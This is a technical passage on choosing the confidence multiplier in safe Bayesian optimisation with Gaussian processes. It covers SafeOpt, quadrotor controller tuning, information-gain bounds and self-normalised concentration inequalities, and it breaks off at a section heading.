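# Choosing the confidence multiplier in safe optimisation with Gaussian processes

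## Safe optimisation with a Gaussian process, and what the multiplier does

Safe optimisation is the search for the best setting of a system through experiments that must not do harm. Each trial of a setting x gives a noisy reading of an unknown function f. The experimenter wants a setting where f is large, but f(x) must be at least a threshold h in every trial, including the early ones, when there is hardly any data.

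The usual approach starts from a seed, one or more settings that the experimenter already knows to be safe, and works outwards. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts f at untried settings and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. Multiplying that standard deviation by the confidence multiplier gives the half-width of an interval around the prediction. A setting counts as safe if the lower end of its interval is at least h.

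Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, used the approach to tune a position controller on a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. One of the controller's two gains set how hard the drone corrected a position error, and the other damped its velocity. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and five seconds of flight data gave a score that penalised tracking error and control effort. With the starting gains, −0.4 and −0.4, the drone flew stably but badly. Lower gains made the controller unstable, and positive gains, which the search range also included, would have crashed the drone. The threshold ruled out any pair of gains that scored much worse than the starting pair.

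Medicine has the same problem. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm on which most later work builds. They had partly in mind spinal-cord stimulation, where a bad electrode configuration can be painful. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) used StageOpt, a two-stage relative of SafeOpt, in clinical experiments.

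### Kernel, norm and noise

A Gaussian process treats the values of f at any finite collection of settings as jointly Gaussian. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at x and x′, which reflects how much we can learn about one value from a reading of the other. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between the two settings measured in length-scales. The length-scale is the experimenter's guess at how fast f varies. Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 0.05 for each drone gain because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 to alter performance greatly.

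After t readings, which form a column y, the posterior mean and variance at a setting x are

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

K_t is the t-by-t matrix of kernel values among the settings already tried, k_t(x) is the column of kernel values between those settings and x, and λ, the regulariser, is the noise variance entered into the formulas. The readings y appear only in the mean. The standard deviation depends on which settings were tried, so a surprising reading does not widen it, and any protection against surprises has to come from the multiplier.

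The kernel also defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps, Σ α_j k(x_j, ·), and limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is ΣΣ α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j), so a function has a large norm if it takes large values or varies faster than the kernel does. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, note that the norm limits how much a function can change between two settings. If k(x, x) = 1 and the norm is at most B, a bound the experimenter has to supply, then f stays between −B and B, and it changes by at most B√(2 − 2ρ) between two settings with kernel value ρ.

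The usual assumption is that the noise ε is sub-Gaussian with constant R, which means that the average of exp(νε) is at most exp(R²ν²/2) for every number ν, whatever happened in earlier trials. Large errors are then no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Normal noise meets this condition, and so does any zero-mean noise between −R and R. The regulariser λ need not equal R²; Chowdhury and Gopalan treat it as a free parameter of the algorithm.

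The running example has k(x, x) = 1, λ = R² = 0.01, B = 10, h = 0 and an allowed failure probability δ = 0.01. The norm, noise variance and δ come from a simulation in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024). Before any trial, the standard deviation is therefore 1 everywhere, a reading is typically off by about 0.1, and f may take any value between −10 and 10. With no data, the interval at every setting is centred on zero, so its lower end is negative and no setting passes, which is why the seed has to come from outside the model.

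### One round of SafeOpt

At step t the algorithm has t − 1 readings. For every candidate setting it computes the interval

μ_{t−1}(x) ± β_t σ_{t−1}(x)

where β_t is the confidence multiplier. It then intersects this interval with those of earlier steps, so that the bounds can tighten but never loosen. Call the ends of the result l_t(x) and u_t(x).

SafeOpt uses these bounds to build the safe set S_t. The original version also uses a Lipschitz constant L, a known limit on the slope of f. If x is already in the safe set, f(x) is at least l_t(x), and f can drop by at most L·d(x, x′) between x and another setting x′. It therefore adds every x′ for which l_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

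Within the safe set, the algorithm identifies two overlapping groups. The possible maximisers are the settings whose upper bound u_t(x) is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set, so they may still be the optimum. The possible expanders are the settings where, if f(x) were as high as u_t(x), at least one new setting would qualify as safe under the slope argument. SafeOpt next tries the setting with the widest interval across both groups, takes the reading, and updates the mean and variance. When the widest interval is narrower than the accuracy the experimenter wants, the run can stop and return the setting with the highest lower bound.

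Another version needs no Lipschitz constant and counts a setting as safe if its own lower bound satisfies l_t(x) ≥ h. Sui and colleagues mention this option at the end of their theory section. Berkenkamp and colleagues adopt it for the drone because a wrong Lipschitz constant makes the search either too cautious or unsafe, and because the kernel already encodes how smooth f is. They also drop the intersection with earlier intervals. Their safety proof still holds after both changes, but they lose the proof that the search will eventually cover everything it could safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues keep the Lipschitz constant, arguing that an algorithm should use such knowledge when it is available. The running example uses intervals alone, so safety beyond the seed depends entirely on the multiplier.

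The notation for the multiplier differs between papers. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) writes the factor in front of the standard deviation as β_t^(1/2), and the SafeOpt and quadrotor papers do the same. Chowdhury and Gopalan, Fiedler and colleagues, and the StageOpt paper write it as β_t. A "β of 4" is therefore a multiplier of 2 in the first group and 4 in the second. Srinivas and colleagues also use B to bound the squared norm, so the running example would have B = 100 in their notation. Below, β_t is the factor itself and B bounds the norm.

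### Too small and too large

In the running example with the squared exponential kernel, if a single reading at the seed is 2, the mean there is 1.98 and the standard deviation is 0.0995. With a multiplier of 2, the algorithm certifies every setting within 0.82 length-scales of the seed. With a multiplier of 10, it certifies only those within 0.17 length-scales. With a multiplier of 20, the lower bound at the seed itself is −0.01, and the seed stays in the safe set only because the experimenter said it was safe.

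A multiplier that is too small can certify unsafe settings. For example, a multiplier of 2 certifies settings 0.8 length-scales from the seed, but some functions with norm 10 that equal 2 at the seed fall to about −5.3 at that distance. Even with noise-free readings, a value of 2 at the seed and a norm bound of 10 guarantee a non-negative value only within 0.20 length-scales. The fall to −5.3 is a worst case, and many functions with the same norm do not fall that far, but the experimenter cannot tell from one reading whether theirs does.

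If the multiplier is too large, the algorithm certifies no new points as safe. Sui and colleagues warn that overly conservative bounds slow SafeOpt down considerably, and Fiedler and colleagues describe a worse outcome, the algorithm "getting stuck". Repeated trials at the seed may not free it, because although they drive the standard deviation there towards zero, the standard deviation at a neighbour with kernel value ρ cannot fall below √(1 − ρ²) while all the readings come from the seed. If f is 2 at the seed and the multiplier is 10, repeated trials there cannot extend the certified zone beyond 0.20 length-scales. On a fine grid, the algorithm can extend the zone further by measuring at its edge, but if the nearest candidate is 0.25 length-scales away, it can never leave the seed.

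Hard safety requires that no unsafe trial happen, except with some small probability fixed in advance. This rules out the usual machine learning practice of trying a few values of the multiplier and keeping the one that works best, because the clearest sign that the multiplier is too small is an unsafe trial, which the multiplier is meant to prevent. Fiedler and colleagues therefore insist that the setting allows no burn-in or tuning phase. They argue that finding a constant by trial and error and then running SafeOpt with it together amount to a different algorithm for a different problem.

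Solving that different problem can be reasonable. If a robot's crash wastes one run and does no damage, a few crashes may be acceptable in exchange for faster learning, and other methods exist for that case. Even there, a record without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. It takes 299 independent runs without a failure to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and very few people tuning a drone or a therapy will have that many.

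### What the failure probability covers

"The interval holds with probability 99 per cent" can mean four things, depending on whether it refers to one setting or all of them, and to one step or the whole run. Srinivas and colleagues derive the strongest of these guarantees from the weakest, for the case where f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. At one fixed setting and one fixed step, f(x) has a normal distribution around μ_{t−1}(x), and it falls outside the interval with probability at most exp(−β²/2). To cover all N candidates, they add up N such probabilities. To cover every step as well, they divide δ into shares proportional to 1/t², which sum to δ even over an endless run.

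Setting each total equal to δ = 0.01, with N = 1,000 candidates, gives these multipliers:

| The interval must hold at | One step only | Every step (value needed at step 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One setting | 3.03 | 5.35 |
| All 1,000 settings | 4.80 | 6.51 |

The inequalities are somewhat loose, giving 3.03 for one setting at one step when the exact normal figure is 2.58. Still, the same "99 per cent" corresponds to multipliers that differ by a factor of two.

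SafeOpt's safety proof uses the whole-run guarantee, in the bottom right corner, because the algorithm screens all the candidates at every step and may try any setting it wrongly certifies as safe. This guarantee is stricter than safety requires. Safety needs only the lower bounds to hold, and only at the settings the algorithm actually tries, so a run can be safe even if some of the intervals fail. The per-iteration failure rate, which is the probability that the one setting tried at a given step is unsafe, is a much weaker criterion and does not determine the risk over the whole run.

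### Two readings of the same interval

The table assumes a Bayesian reading, in which f is a random draw from the Gaussian process prior and δ limits the failure rate averaged over possible functions and noise. A failure rate of 1 per cent could then mean that one function in a hundred fails in every repetition. Under the frequentist reading, f is a fixed function with norm at most B and only the noise is random, so for each such function δ limits the failure rate over repetitions of the same experiment.

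Fiedler and colleagues hold that safe optimisation is a frequentist problem, which is hard to dispute for the drone, since there is one vehicle with one true response to its gains. Chowdhury and Gopalan, who also work with a fixed f, call the Gaussian process prior "only an aid to algorithm design". The frequentist guarantee requires a larger multiplier. The one they derive contains B as a term, so in the running example it is above 10 even before the noise term is added, compared with 6.51 for the strictest settings in the table.

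Neither guarantee implies the other. Srinivas and colleagues note that a function drawn from the Gaussian process has infinite norm with probability one, because such draws are rougher than the members of the kernel's own space. No finite B therefore bounds their norm. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) reports the same result, and *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) adds that a space has to be "slightly larger" than the kernel's own to contain the draws.

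On a finite grid, a function drawn from the Gaussian process has a finite norm, but the square of that norm equals, on average, the number of grid points. Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt is safe for functions of bounded norm, yet in the original experiments they draw their synthetic test functions from the Gaussian process, on a grid of 50 by 50 points, and describe this as a perfect match with their prior assumptions. These functions have a norm of about 50 on the grid, five times the bound in the running example, and a finer grid would make the norm larger.

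## How the multiplier is derived from the maximum information gain

A frequentist multiplier has to cover two kinds of error. Even with exact readings, the Gaussian process would mispredict f at untried settings, and the norm bound B limits that error. Noise in the readings adds a second error, which is harder to handle because the algorithm uses earlier readings to choose each setting, so its choices depend on past noise. The standard theory bounds the effect of noise using the mutual information between f and the readings.

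### Mutual information and its maximum

The mutual information between the readings y and the function f is the entropy of y minus the entropy that y still has once f is known:

I(y; f) = H(y) − H(y | f)

Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how spread out a distribution is. For jointly Gaussian values with covariance matrix Σ it equals ½ ln det(2πeΣ). The calculation treats f as a draw from the Gaussian process and the noise as normal with variance λ. Under that model, t readings have covariance K_t + λI. If f were known, only the noise would remain, with covariance λI. Subtracting the two entropies gives

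I_t = ½ ln det(2πe(K_t + λI)) − ½ ln det(2πeλI) = ½ ln det(I + K_t/λ)

I_t depends only on where the algorithm measured, not on the values of the readings. The later frequentist proof uses this expression as a property of the matrix K_t and does not require f to be random.

The same quantity can also be calculated by adding up the contribution of each reading. Srinivas and colleagues show that reading number s adds ½ ln(1 + σ²_{s−1}(x_s)/λ), so a reading adds more where the model was more uncertain. In the running example, the first reading adds ½ ln 101 = 2.31. A second reading would add only 0.34 at the same setting, 1.96 at a setting 0.82 length-scales away, and the full 2.31 at one many length-scales away.

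These figures depend heavily on the ratio of prior variance to noise variance, which is 100 in the running example. For the linear controller on the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the prior standard deviation to 5 per cent of the initial controller's performance and the noise standard deviation to 10 per cent, so the ratio is one quarter and the first flight adds only 0.11 to the information gain.

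The maximum information gain γ_t is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) over all choices of t settings. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but a greedy rule that always picks the setting with the largest posterior standard deviation approximates it. Srinivas and colleagues use a known result that this rule achieves at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the maximum, so dividing the greedy rule's gain by 0.63 gives an upper bound on γ_t. The standard deviation does not depend on the readings, so the experimenter can calculate this bound before the first trial.

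### How fast γ_t grows

In the running example, γ_t is close to 2.31t if the domain is large enough for all the readings to be far apart. Most of the theory concerns a fixed domain, where the readings get closer together as they accumulate.

The linear kernel, xᵀx′, is the easiest case for bounding γ_t. With d parameters, K_t has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to at most t if no setting has length above 1. The determinant is largest when these eigenvalues are equal, so γ_t is at most (d/2) ln(1 + t/(dλ)). With two parameters, 100 readings and λ = 0.01, this bound is 8.5.

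For other kernels K_t has no such fixed limit on its rank. The Matérn kernels are a family with a smoothness parameter ν. Small values of ν allow rough functions, and the kernel approaches the squared exponential as ν grows. The first growth rates for these kernels came from Srinivas and colleagues. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, improved them and proved that the new rates are correct up to constant factors. For d parameters, and with constants left out, the rates are:

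| Kernel | Srinivas and colleagues | Janz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d ln t | – |
| Squared exponential | (ln t)^(d+1) | (ln t)^(d+1) / (ln ln t)^d |
| Matérn | t^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) · ln t | t^(d/(2ν+d)) |

The change is largest for Matérn kernels. For the drone experiments, which used ν = 3/2 and tuned two parameters at a time, the exponent falls from 2/3 to 2/5. Ten times as many readings then multiply γ_t by about 2.5, compared with up to 4.6 times a logarithmic factor under the older rate.

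Janz and colleagues state their two-sided result for a regulariser λ between 1 and the number of readings, which excludes λ = 0.01. The information gain still grows at the same order in t for any fixed λ below 1. Their upper bounds hold for every positive λ, and their lower bound at λ = 1 also holds for smaller λ because lowering λ can only increase the information gain.

Their proof also explains why the growth is slow. They place a grid of (M + 1)^d points over the domain and split the kernel into two parts. One part contains everything that exact readings on the grid would determine, and its rank is of order M^d. The other part is a remainder whose value at a setting x is the posterior variance that exact grid readings would leave there, at most ε_M². From this they bound the effective dimension, a soft count of the eigenvalues of K_t that are at least λ. For any t readings it is at most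 of order

M^d + (t/λ) ε_M²

With a Matérn kernel, ε_M shrinks like M^(−ν). The two terms balance when M is (t/λ)^(1/(2ν+d)), which gives an effective dimension of order (t/λ)^(d/(2ν+d)). With the squared exponential kernel, ε_M shrinks faster than exponentially, so a much coarser grid is enough. An integral over all regularisers from λ upwards then converts the effective dimension into the information gain.

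These rates cannot be used directly in a multiplier because they omit the constants. For the squared exponential kernel in one dimension, an explicit bound can be calculated by hand. Suppose the candidates span two length-scales, from −1 to 1. Expanding the kernel as a power series splits K_t into terms m = 0, 1, 2, …, and a reading contributes at most 1 to the term m = 0 and at most 1/(e·m!) to each later one. Because the determinant of a positive definite matrix is at most the product of its diagonal entries, 2γ_t is at most ln(1 + t/λ) plus the sum over m ≥ 1 of ln(1 + t/(λ·e·m!)). With λ = 0.01, the bound on γ_t is 13.4 for 10 readings, 21.2 for 100 and 30.2 for 1,000. If the candidates covered a range wide enough to keep 100 readings far apart, γ_100 would be about 231.

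### The first frequentist formula

Srinivas and colleagues gave the first multiplier of this kind. In the notation used here it is

β_t² = 2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ)

In their own notation, the first term is 2B. Sui and colleagues adopted the formula for SafeOpt. Chowdhury and Gopalan quote it with a small difference, writing γ_{t−1}, which counts only the readings available at step t, where the original has γ_t.

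The formula assumes that the absolute value of the noise never exceeds a known bound σ, which is stricter than the sub-Gaussian condition, and that the posterior uses σ² as its regulariser. The proof tracks how noise contributes to the squared error of the posterior mean from step to step, using a norm that gives more weight to errors at measured settings. Freedman's inequality bounds the probability that the accumulated noise is too large at a given step. The proof then divides δ among the steps, as the Bayesian derivation does.

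The resulting multiplier is far too large to use. In the running example, with the candidates spanning two length-scales, it is about 1,200 after 10 readings. Even if all ten readings came from the seed, the standard deviation there would be about 0.03, so the interval would reach nearly 40 either side of the mean. The norm bound alone confines f to between −10 and 10.

### Separating bias from noise

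The modern bound comes from a cleaner analysis of the same error. Chowdhury and Gopalan do this analysis for a regulariser close to 1, and the steps work for any λ > 0.

Write φ(x) for the kernel bump k(x, ·), regarded as a vector, possibly with infinitely many entries. Every function in the kernel's space then satisfies f(x) = φ(x)ᵀf. Let

V_t = λI + Σ φ(x_s)φ(x_s)ᵀ and S_t = Σ ε_s φ(x_s)

with both sums running over the t readings so far. V_t records where the algorithm has measured, and S_t collects the noise. In these terms the posterior variance is

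σ_t²(x) = λ φ(x)ᵀ V_t⁻¹ φ(x)

and the posterior mean is φ(x)ᵀ V_t⁻¹ Σ φ(x_s) y_s. Substituting y_s = f(x_s) + ε_s turns the last sum into (V_t − λI)f + S_t, so that

μ_t(x) − f(x) = −λ φ(x)ᵀ V_t⁻¹ f + φ(x)ᵀ V_t⁻¹ S_t

The first term is the bias, which would exist even without noise because the regulariser shrinks predictions towards zero and the readings do not determine f everywhere. The second term is the effect of the noise.

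The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds an inner product by the product of two lengths. Here the useful notion of length weights vectors by V_t⁻¹, because the length of φ(x) is then σ_t(x)/√λ. For the bias, the other vector is f. Since V_t is at least λI, the weighted length of f is at most B/√λ, and

|bias| ≤ λ · σ_t(x)/√λ · B/√λ = B σ_t(x)

This is why B enters the multiplier as it stands. For the noise, the same inequality gives

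|noise term| ≤ (σ_t(x)/√λ) · √(S_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ S_t)

The setting x now appears only through σ_t(x). The last factor is the same for all settings, so one bound on it covers the whole domain, however many candidates there are. The Bayesian multipliers in the earlier table, by contrast, had to grow with the number of candidates.

### Bounding the noise at every step at once

It remains to bound S_tᵀV_t⁻¹S_t, which in terms of kernel matrices is

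εᵀ K_t (K_t + λI)⁻¹ ε

where ε is the column of noise values. If the settings were fixed in advance, the average of this quantity would be at most R² times the effective dimension. But the algorithm picks its settings in response to earlier noise, and K_t and ε are therefore not independent. A self-normalised inequality deals with this by comparing the noise with a limit built from the same K_t, whatever settings the algorithm happened to choose. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) traces the standard inequality of this type to Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. Their version depends on the number of dimensions, and Chowdhury and Gopalan extended the idea to kernels, whose feature vectors can have infinitely many.

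The proof begins with any fixed function g and the quantity

M_t(g) = exp( Σ [ε_s g(x_s)/R − g(x_s)²/2] )

This quantity equals 1 before the first reading. Each new reading multiplies it by a factor whose average, given everything that happened before, is at most 1. This bound is the sub-Gaussian condition with ν = g(x_s)/R. It holds even though x_s depends on earlier noise, because x_s is already fixed when the reading is taken and only ε_s is still random.

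A single g would detect only noise that happens to line up with it. The proof therefore averages M_t(g) over functions g drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel k/λ. This average is a Gaussian integral with a closed form:

M_t = det(I + K_t/λ)^(−1/2) · exp( εᵀK_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ε / (2R²) )

Averaging keeps the two properties that matter, so M_t also starts at 1 and does not grow on average. Such a non-negative process has probability at most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ, at any step of an endless run. If M_t stays below 1/δ, taking logarithms gives

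εᵀ K_t (K_t + λI)⁻¹ ε ≤ R² ( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

for all t together. There is no need to divide δ among the steps, which is what produced much of the surplus in the older formula. The Gaussian process in this argument is only a convenient way of averaging over directions in which the noise might point, and f itself stays fixed.

Combining the pieces gives the whole-run guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting x and every number of readings t satisfy

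|μ_t(x) − f(x)| ≤ [ B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ) ] σ_t(x)

After one reading in the running example, the bracket is 10 + √(4.62 + 9.21) = 13.7. The noise part is 3.7, compared with the 2.58 that an exact normal interval needs at one setting and one step. Covering the entire run therefore adds surprisingly little to the multiplier at the start, and most of the multiplier comes from the norm bound of 10.

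### Where γ_t enters

Up to this point the bound contains no maximum. The determinant is the one for the settings the algorithm actually tried, and the experimenter can compute it. γ_t comes in only with the last step, which uses ln det(I + K_t/λ) ≤ 2γ_t and leaves

B + (R/√λ) √( 2γ_t + 2 ln(1/δ) )

Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the proof of safety does not need this step, and they recommend that practitioners use the information actually gained. The step lets researchers prove guarantees before any data exist. For instance, Chowdhury and Gopalan bound the regret of an algorithm without safety constraints, where regret is the total amount by which T trials fall short of the best setting. Their bound is of order √T(B√γ_T + γ_T), which guarantees that the average shortfall per trial approaches zero only if γ_T grows more slowly than √T.

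Whether the shortfall is guaranteed to vanish depends on the growth rate used. With the drone's kernel and two parameters, the older exponent of 2/3 is too large to give this guarantee, but the sharp exponent of 2/5 is small enough. A third parameter would raise the sharp exponent to exactly 1/2, and the guarantee would be lost. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* notes that Chowdhury and Gopalan's improvement was only logarithmic and still did not guarantee a vanishing shortfall for certain kernels.

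For the width of the intervals, though, the improvement is very large. The figures below are for the running example at the first step after the given number of readings, with candidates spanning two length-scales and the explicit bound on γ_t from above:

| Readings | Bound on γ_t | Multiplier of Srinivas and colleagues | Self-normalised multiplier with 2γ_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.4 | about 1,200 | 16.0 |
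| 100 | 21.2 | about 2,200 | 17.2 |
| 1,000 | 30.2 | about 3,700 | 18.3 |

If the domain had room to keep all readings far apart, the self-normalised multiplier would instead be 17.4, 31.7 and 78.0. The kernel, noise level and norm bound are the same, so the difference between 18.3 and 78.0 comes entirely from the domain.

Definitions of information gain can differ by a factor of two, so anyone who copies γ_t from one paper into another's formula should check which definition each uses. Janz and colleagues define it as Γ = ln det(I + K/λ), twice the γ used here, so their noise term contains Γ + 2 ln(1/δ), which is 2γ + 2 ln(1/δ) in the notation here. Entering γ in place of Γ would reduce the noise part after 100 readings from 7.2 to 5.5, and the proof would no longer apply to the resulting interval. Using Γ where a formula expects γ only makes the interval wider.

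### The regulariser in the published formulas

The result as Chowdhury and Gopalan state it looks slightly different:

β_t = B + R √( 2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

The index is t − 1 because only t − 1 readings are available at step t. The missing factor 1/√λ and the additional 1 both come from the regulariser. Their theorem sets λ to 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of trials. They use a value slightly above 1 because K_t is singular whenever the algorithm repeats a setting. Their proof handles this by adding a small variance of 2/T to the averaging process. Over T steps, this adds at most 2 to the logarithm of the determinant, which produces the 1 inside the bracket. Applying their inequality to the kernel k/λ and letting the added variance shrink to zero gives the general bound without the 1, for any λ and for repeated settings.

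With R = 0.1 and T = 100, λ is 1.02 and their multiplier after one reading is 10.3, compared with 13.7 in the table, where λ = 0.01. The larger regulariser also gives the data less weight, which raises the standard deviation at the seed from 0.0995 to 0.71. The interval therefore extends 7.3 either side of the mean instead of 1.4, making it more than five times as wide despite the smaller multiplier. Multipliers from different papers are comparable only if the regulariser is the same.

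It is a mistake to combine the smaller multiplier from one convention with the smaller standard deviation from the other. When λ = R², the general bound has R/√λ = 1, so the noise level disappears from the multiplier. Leaving an R in front of the square root then shrinks the noise part by a factor of ten in the running example. Chowdhury and Gopalan do this in their simulations, where they set λ = R² and choose β_t by the formula above, a combination their theorem does not cover. On temperature-sensor data they also set γ_t to 1, a value they found by cross-validation. The noise variance there was 5 per cent of the average variance of the sensors, so with λ = R² a single reading from an average sensor already gives an information gain of ½ ln 21 ≈ 1.5, which is more than 1. These experiments measured regret and did not rely on the intervals for safety, but they do not test the multiplier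 that the theorem supports.

The same question arises for safe optimisation in Lemma 4.1 of Berkenkamp and colleagues, which they base on Chowdhury and Gopalan. Its multiplier at step n is

B + 4σ √( γ_{(n−1)|I|} + 1 + ln(1/δ) )

where σ is the noise constant and |I| is the number of functions measured in each experiment. A flight that yields one performance score and one separate safety score counts as two readings. The posterior uses σ² as its regulariser.

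If the regulariser were close to 1, a factor of √2·σ would be enough, so 4σ would be generous. With σ² as the regulariser, the corresponding factor in the general bound is √2, without σ, so which multiplier is larger depends on σ. The lemma's multiplier is always larger when σ is above √2/4, about 0.35, and smaller when σ is small. In the running example, after 100 readings of one function, the lemma's multiplier is 12.1 and the general bound's is 17.2.

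A change of units shows that something is wrong with the lemma as written. If the experimenter records f in millimetres instead of metres, the readings, the noise and the posterior standard deviation become 1,000 times larger, and the kernel and regulariser become a million times larger. The information gain and the norm of f relative to the rescaled kernel stay the same, and a valid multiplier should too. The ratio R/√λ also stays the same, but 4σ becomes 1,000 times larger.

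The lemma also has a direct counterexample, in which the domain has a single setting, f = 0, B = 0.1, the noise is normal with σ = 0.1, and δ = 0.01. After one reading, γ_1 is 2.31 and the lemma's multiplier is 1.23. The error divided by the posterior standard deviation has very nearly a standard normal distribution, so the interval misses f about 22 per cent of the time, whereas the lemma's limit is 1 per cent for the entire run. The general bound gives a multiplier of 3.8, and the interval then misses f about once in 8,000 repetitions.

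The counterexample disappears with B = 10 because the norm term is then large enough to cover the noise at this one setting. The drone flights do not depend on the lemma, since Berkenkamp and colleagues used a constant multiplier of 2 for the linear controller. If the noise has sub-Gaussian constant R = σ and the posterior uses σ² as its regulariser, replacing 4σ by √2 restores the guarantee for every value of σ and B. Berkenkamp and colleagues' footnote defines the noise constant by how fast the tails decay, which determines it only up to a numerical factor, so anyone who uses the repaired formula should first check that σ also satisfies the definition of R given earlier.

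## Why the theoretical width is often too large to use

Suppose the algorithm takes one reading at the seed in the running example and gets y = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the reading is ten noise standard deviations above the threshold of 0. Few experimenters would doubt that the seed is safe, but the theoretical interval is too wide to certify it.

### One reading at the seed

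After this reading the posterior mean at the seed is 1/1.01 = 0.990 and the posterior standard deviation is √(0.01/1.01) = 0.0995. At a setting whose kernel value with the seed is ρ, the mean is 0.990ρ and the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²/1.01). The algorithm certifies that setting if

0.990ρ ≥ β √(1 − ρ²/1.01)

With a multiplier of 2, this holds whenever ρ is at least 0.90. For the squared exponential kernel, that covers every setting within 0.46 length-scales of the seed.

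The self-normalised multiplier after one reading is 13.7. The interval then reaches 1.37 below the mean, but the threshold is only 0.990 below it, so the seed fails the test. Every other setting fails too, because its mean is lower and its standard deviation larger. A Lipschitz constant would not help, because it can only extend safety from a setting whose lower bound is already above the threshold.

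The 2010 formula of Srinivas and colleagues gives about 260 at t = 1 and about 450 at t = 2, when the algorithm would first use this reading.

| Multiplier | Lower bound at the seed | Reach beyond the seed | Readings needed to certify the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a common constant) | 0.79 | 0.46 length-scales | 1 |
| 13.7 (self-normalised) | −0.37 | none | 3 |
| 260 (2010 formula, t = 1) | −24.9 | none | about 1.3 million |

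The values in the last column are for the case where further readings at the seed also average 1 and the candidates span two length-scales. They account for the growth of both theoretical multipliers with γ_t as readings accumulate.

Even after the seed passes the safety test, progress is slow. After ten readings at the seed, the self-normalised multiplier is 16.0, and the algorithm can certify only settings within 0.054 length-scales of the seed. This distance rises to 0.057 after a hundred readings but falls back to 0.054 after a thousand, because the bound on γ_t keeps rising while the standard deviation at neighbouring settings has almost stopped falling. If the candidates are 0.1 length-scales apart, the algorithm can never certify a neighbour with the theoretical multiplier by repeating the reading at the seed, whereas with a multiplier of 2 it can certify four candidates on each side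 immediately.

Some of this caution is justified, because a function with norm 10 that equals 1 at the seed can fall to zero within 0.10 length-scales. Even exact readings at the seed could not certify anything further away. The theoretical reach is a little over half that limit. The reach of 0.46 depends on f varying much more slowly than the norm bound allows.

### Where the excess comes from

The 2010 formula has the largest excess width, which comes from its numerical constants. For t = 1, the quantity under the square root is about 67,800. The norm bound contributes only 200 of this, and the rest comes from the noise term, which has a factor of 300 and a cubed logarithm. For the same function and reading, the self-normalised proof reduces the square root of the noise term from about 260 to 3.7.

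The later formulas also differ, though by less. Berkenkamp and colleagues and the StageOpt paper both rely on the theorem of Chowdhury and Gopalan, but the former put a factor of 4σ in front of the square root and the latter uses √2·σ. For a fair comparison, the running example can be recorded in units where the noise level is 1, which leaves B and the information gain unchanged. The multiplier after one reading is then 21.3 with the factor of 4 and 14.0 with √2.

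Another part of the excess comes from using γ_t, which is a maximum over all possible designs. The design that attains this maximum spreads its readings over the whole search range, which for the drone includes the positive gains that crash it. A safe algorithm starts at the seed and works outwards, so its early readings lie close together and give overlapping information. Ten readings at the seed give an information gain of 3.5, whereas the explicit bound on γ_10 is 13.4. The difference already matters at the second reading. The multiplier is 13.8 when calculated from the information gain of two readings at the seed, and the seed passes. Using γ_2 instead raises the multiplier to 14.3, and the seed fails by about 0.01. Restricting the maximum to safe designs would help, but the experimenter would have to know in advance which designs are safe.

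Computing γ_t exactly is too hard in practice, so people bound it instead. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020) write in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* that even this "proves challenging". Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) point out in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that the known growth rates are no use to a control engineer, who needs a number for a finite data set. A kernel built for a particular application may not have a known growth rate at all. The greedy rule gives a number, but its correction factor widens the interval. If the greedy gain is 10, dividing by 0.63 gives a bound of 15.8, which raises the noise part of the multiplier from 5.4 to 6.4.

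### One multiplier for the whole domain

The theoretical interval has to hold at every setting, tried or not, and it does so with one multiplier. This is why the seed fails despite such a clear reading. The error of the posterior mean at the seed is

μ_1 − f = (ε − 0.01 f)/1.01

where ε is the noise in the reading. Since f lies between −10 and 10, the regulariser can shift the mean by at most 0.099, which is about one posterior standard deviation. The general bound allows ten standard deviations for the same bias, because at a setting far from all the data the prediction really can be wrong by that much.

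A much narrower interval would be enough for this setting at this step. With normal noise, ε pushes the mean up by more than 0.23 only 1 per cent of the time. Adding the largest possible bias gives 0.33, or 3.3 posterior standard deviations, and a lower bound of 0.66 at the seed. The algorithm could not use 3.3 as its multiplier throughout, because the calculation covers no other setting or later step. But it shows how much of the 13.7 is needed only to cover settings that the algorithm is not about to try.

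Improving only the noise term would not make the seed pass. After one reading, the seed passes only if the multiplier is at most 9.95, and the norm term alone is 10.

### Several constraints and a cautious norm bound

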